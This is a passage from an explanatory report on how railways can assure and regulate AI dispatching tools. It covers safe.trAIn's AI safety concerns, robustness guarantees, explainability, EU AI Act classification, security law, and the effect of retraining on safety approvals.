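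To understand the model, the researchers tested whether the network had learned the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "human on the rails". It had learned both, but their scores were identical, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was relying on context common to both. A network that reacts to the surroundings instead of the person could pass many tests and still fail to detect someone standing in an unusual place.

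Zeller and Schnitzer also report the project's progress on its list of 22 AI safety concerns, seven of which appeared earlier in the comparison with dispatching.

| Type of evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the trained model | Over- or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Checks of the data | Bias, wrong labels, unrepresentative data, poor separation of training and test data |
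| Reviews and documents | Performance requirements, operating conditions, development records, data sources, understanding of the data, model design, transparency |
| Integration, hardware and field tests | Integration faults, hardware problems, operational data |
| Not demonstrated | Synthetic data, rare cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Considered irrelevant | Concept drift |

The project identified methods it considers suitable for 17 of the 22. The proof is still incomplete, because the case study covered only selected functions and experts still had to choose many of the pass marks. The project could not show that simulated images are close enough to real ones, and it lacked reliable ways to find rare cases. It also did not deal with uncertainty or apply the existing methods for detecting drift.

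### What a dispatching system could reuse

This structure suits a dispatching project well, since the project can turn each listed concern into requirements with pass marks and assign the evidence to a stage of development. It can also automate evidence collection in the same way, so that each new version of the model comes with fresh test results.

The four concerns that safe.trAIn left open also apply to dispatching, where they matter more. A reinforcement-learning policy may learn almost entirely from simulated traffic. It helps most in rare disruptions, its inputs include uncertain forecasts, and the traffic changes with every new timetable.

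A dispatching project also has to consider *concept drift*, a change in the right answer to the same input. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it because the people and objects a train has to detect will not change much during its lifetime. In dispatching, a new staff roster alone can change the right answer, as in the earlier case where train B's driver had to take over another train.

A railway would have to replace the 1 per cent target. A natural alternative is to require that the AI be as good as a dispatcher, though Walter and Hegemann raise a difficulty with such comparisons. In their planned experiment, the robot and a worker inspect the same trains, and each will probably find defects that the other misses. They leave open whether the robot's extra finds may compensate for its extra misses, and suggest that this might be allowed only between functions with the same SIL. The same restriction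 makes sense in dispatching. An AI that resolves ten conflicts better than a dispatcher and ten worse can still be as good overall, but saving time cannot make up for sending a train towards track workers.

Another obstacle is that degraded mode provides few real cases for testing whether an AI tool's advice is safe. At Bad Aibling, staff used the substitute signal 12 times in about three months. At that rate, one signal box would need about six years to provide 300 cases. Fifty boxes could provide them in six weeks if they really were similar. Until a railway has such data, it can more easily defend a safety case in which the tool is switched off in degraded mode.

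### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the Alstom proposals

The closest thing to a general standard for AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It covers every step from collecting data to producing an output, and recommends protective architecture, robust training and monitoring in service. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements that an assessor could certify a product against. A more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still under development, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

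Carmakers are slightly ahead with ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, which describes how to build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles. Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify which AI safety requirements a system must fulfil. A railway that follows its steps still has to set those requirements itself.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. To change this, they recommend work on robustness, explainability and a precise definition of the conditions in which a system may operate. In 2025, German standards bodies published DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a specification for such definitions.

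Their most concrete proposal on robustness is a type of neural network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change. Let *g* be the policy's score for "A first" minus its score for "B first". If the network guarantees that

|*g*(*s*) − *g*(*s*′)| ≤ *K* · *d*(*s*, *s*′)

for all inputs *s* and *s*′, the decision cannot change within a distance of |*g*(*s*)| / *K*. With a lead of 4 points and a *K* of 2 points per minute, A stays first for any error of less than two minutes. Ordinary tests can only find reversals, so they give an upper limit. If an attack reverses the decision with a three-minute error, the true margin lies between two and three minutes. When the guaranteed margin is too small, the software can pass the decision to a person. An assessor could use such a guarantee as evidence of stability, but not of good decisions.

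Explainability is further from being usable evidence. Common techniques estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that these estimates can mislead when inputs are correlated. Delays of trains on the same line usually are correlated, so a technique might attribute a decision to one train's delay when it depended on the delay of the train behind it. For now, they consider explanations trustworthy only when they come from models that people can understand by design, such as small decision trees. This supports DB InfraGO's choice to keep the final decision in an optimiser with written constraints.

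### How the EU AI Act treats rail

Most of the AI Act's technical duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes of July 2026. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

One way the EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's help pages for the Act, the list's entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Rail traffic is not on the list, so AI dispatching does not become high-risk this way.

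An AI system can also be high-risk through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. It is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment. Annex I includes the directive on rail interoperability, which sets common technical rules for European railways.

Whether a dispatching tool is a *safety component* depends on its purpose and on what would happen if it failed. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for purposes such as optimising performance or making service more efficient, provided they have no bearing on safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that the previous definition risked making too many systems high-risk. But even a system meant only to save time is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

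The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) use home heating to illustrate what counts as a safety component. AI that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not, because a fault would leave the house cold or raise the heating bill. A tool that recommends the order in which trains run while the interlocking works resembles the scheduling AI. If staff also follow its advice when they authorise trains past failed signals, it is closer to the AI that controls the boiler.

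The third-party condition may exclude many dispatching tools. EU rail law classes traffic management as a functional subsystem, while third-party verification mainly concerns structural subsystems, such as signalling and rolling stock. A dispatching tool sold as separate software might therefore never meet the condition, but one built into signalling equipment could.

Even a high-risk rail system faces few direct duties under the Act, because the interoperability directive is listed in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2) as amended, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to products in that section, along with three articles on test environments under certain conditions. The detailed requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight do not apply directly. They can affect railways later, because the EU must take them into account when it writes new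 technical rules under the directive.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications are high-risk and therefore face stringent requirements. Many may be high-risk, but the claim about requirements leaves out the exception for Section B. In practice, the common safety method and the railway standards still determine what an approving body will ask for, but the Act is a useful checklist. Walter and Hegemann found no agreement on whether ARGO is high-risk, but they had already put the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in their hazard log.

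The classification remains somewhat uncertain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are a consultation draft, and they state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Security duties and other countries

EU security law applies to railways more directly than the AI Act does. The NIS2 Directive takes effect through national laws, which require infrastructure managers and train operators to manage risks to their networks and computers, including risks from suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Severe disruption to the service can make an incident significant, so an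 attack that shuts down an AI dispatching tool could be reportable even if the interlocking kept every train safe.

Britain kept its own version of the common safety method after leaving the EU, so a railway there chooses from the same three ways to accept a risk. Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act, but this makes little practical difference for an AI dispatching tool because the Act adds so few direct duties for rail.

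US federal rules for computer-based signalling and train control require a railroad to show that a new product will not raise risk above its previous level. This resembles the European comparison with a reference system. The rules generally exclude existing types of dispatching-office software, but they cover any part that performs safety-critical functions in a new train control system. As in Europe, the requirements for an AI tool therefore depend on how it can affect a train.

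China is planning a national system for evaluating the safety and risks of railway AI, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *国家铁路局：开展人工智能技术在列车、基础设施和运营维护等系统的应用研究* (2026). The system is part of the National Railway Administration's technology plan for 2026 to 2030, which also calls for railway-specific AI models that can predict and make decisions. The newspaper's short October report gives no test criteria, deadline or responsible body for the evaluation system. If China does set national criteria, its railway projects could share them, whereas each European project currently has to work out its own.

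### What retraining does to an approval

An approval applies to a particular version of a system under stated conditions. When developers retrain a dispatching policy for a new timetable, the railway has to decide whether the change is significant under the common safety method. It also has to consider earlier changes that it judged too small to assess, so five minor retrainings may together require a full assessment.

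The AI Act similarly treats a change as a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's purpose. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, high-risk critical-infrastructure systems in use before 2 December 2027 generally stay outside the Act until they undergo "significant changes in their design". Neither rule applies directly to most rail systems, but the first suggests a sensible approach. A railway can describe in its original safety case how it will retrain the policy, which data it may use, what must stay the same and which tests each new version has to pass. The assessor then approves the procedure along with the first version.

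How much evidence survives retraining depends on where the safety claim rests. The table shows this for a tool that only recommends train orders.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation can move a train without the interlocking | Design and tests of the interfaces | Still valid if the interfaces have not changed |
| Staff do not use the tool in degraded mode | A screen that goes blank after a signal failure, and records of drills | Still valid |
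| The tool warns staff when its data are missing | Tests with frozen and interrupted data feeds | Repeat if the warning depends on the model |
| Its advice is at least as good as dispatchers' own decisions | Comparisons for each type of disruption | Repeat in full |
| Dispatchers can run the area without it | Drills with the tool switched off | Still valid while staff keep practising |

If the safety claim rests on the model itself, much less of the evidence still applies after retraining. Suppose a railway uses the tool in degraded mode at a signal box with 48 such cases a year, and retrains the model every year. Each version would be used in only 48 cases, fewer than the 300 needed to support a 1 per cent failure probability. Even with no failures, 48 cases would show only that the probability is below about 6 per cent.

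Developers can test a new version on cases recorded for the old one. But if they study the cases that the old version got wrong and train the new one on them, a good result may only show that the new version has learned those cases. Walter and Hegemann treat this kind of leak between test and training data as a safety problem, because it makes a model look better than it is. The assessor can prevent it by keeping some cases hidden from the developers and replacing them once a version has failed on them.

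The cost of all this may discourage retraining that would improve the tool. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that retraining after drift can also require redefining the operating conditions, which is slow and expensive. A railway may then keep an outdated policy in service because its approval is still valid. To avoid this, the safety case can state when an approval lapses, for example when the timetable changes or forecast errors exceed a set limit. Dispatchers then work without the tool until a new version has passed its tests.
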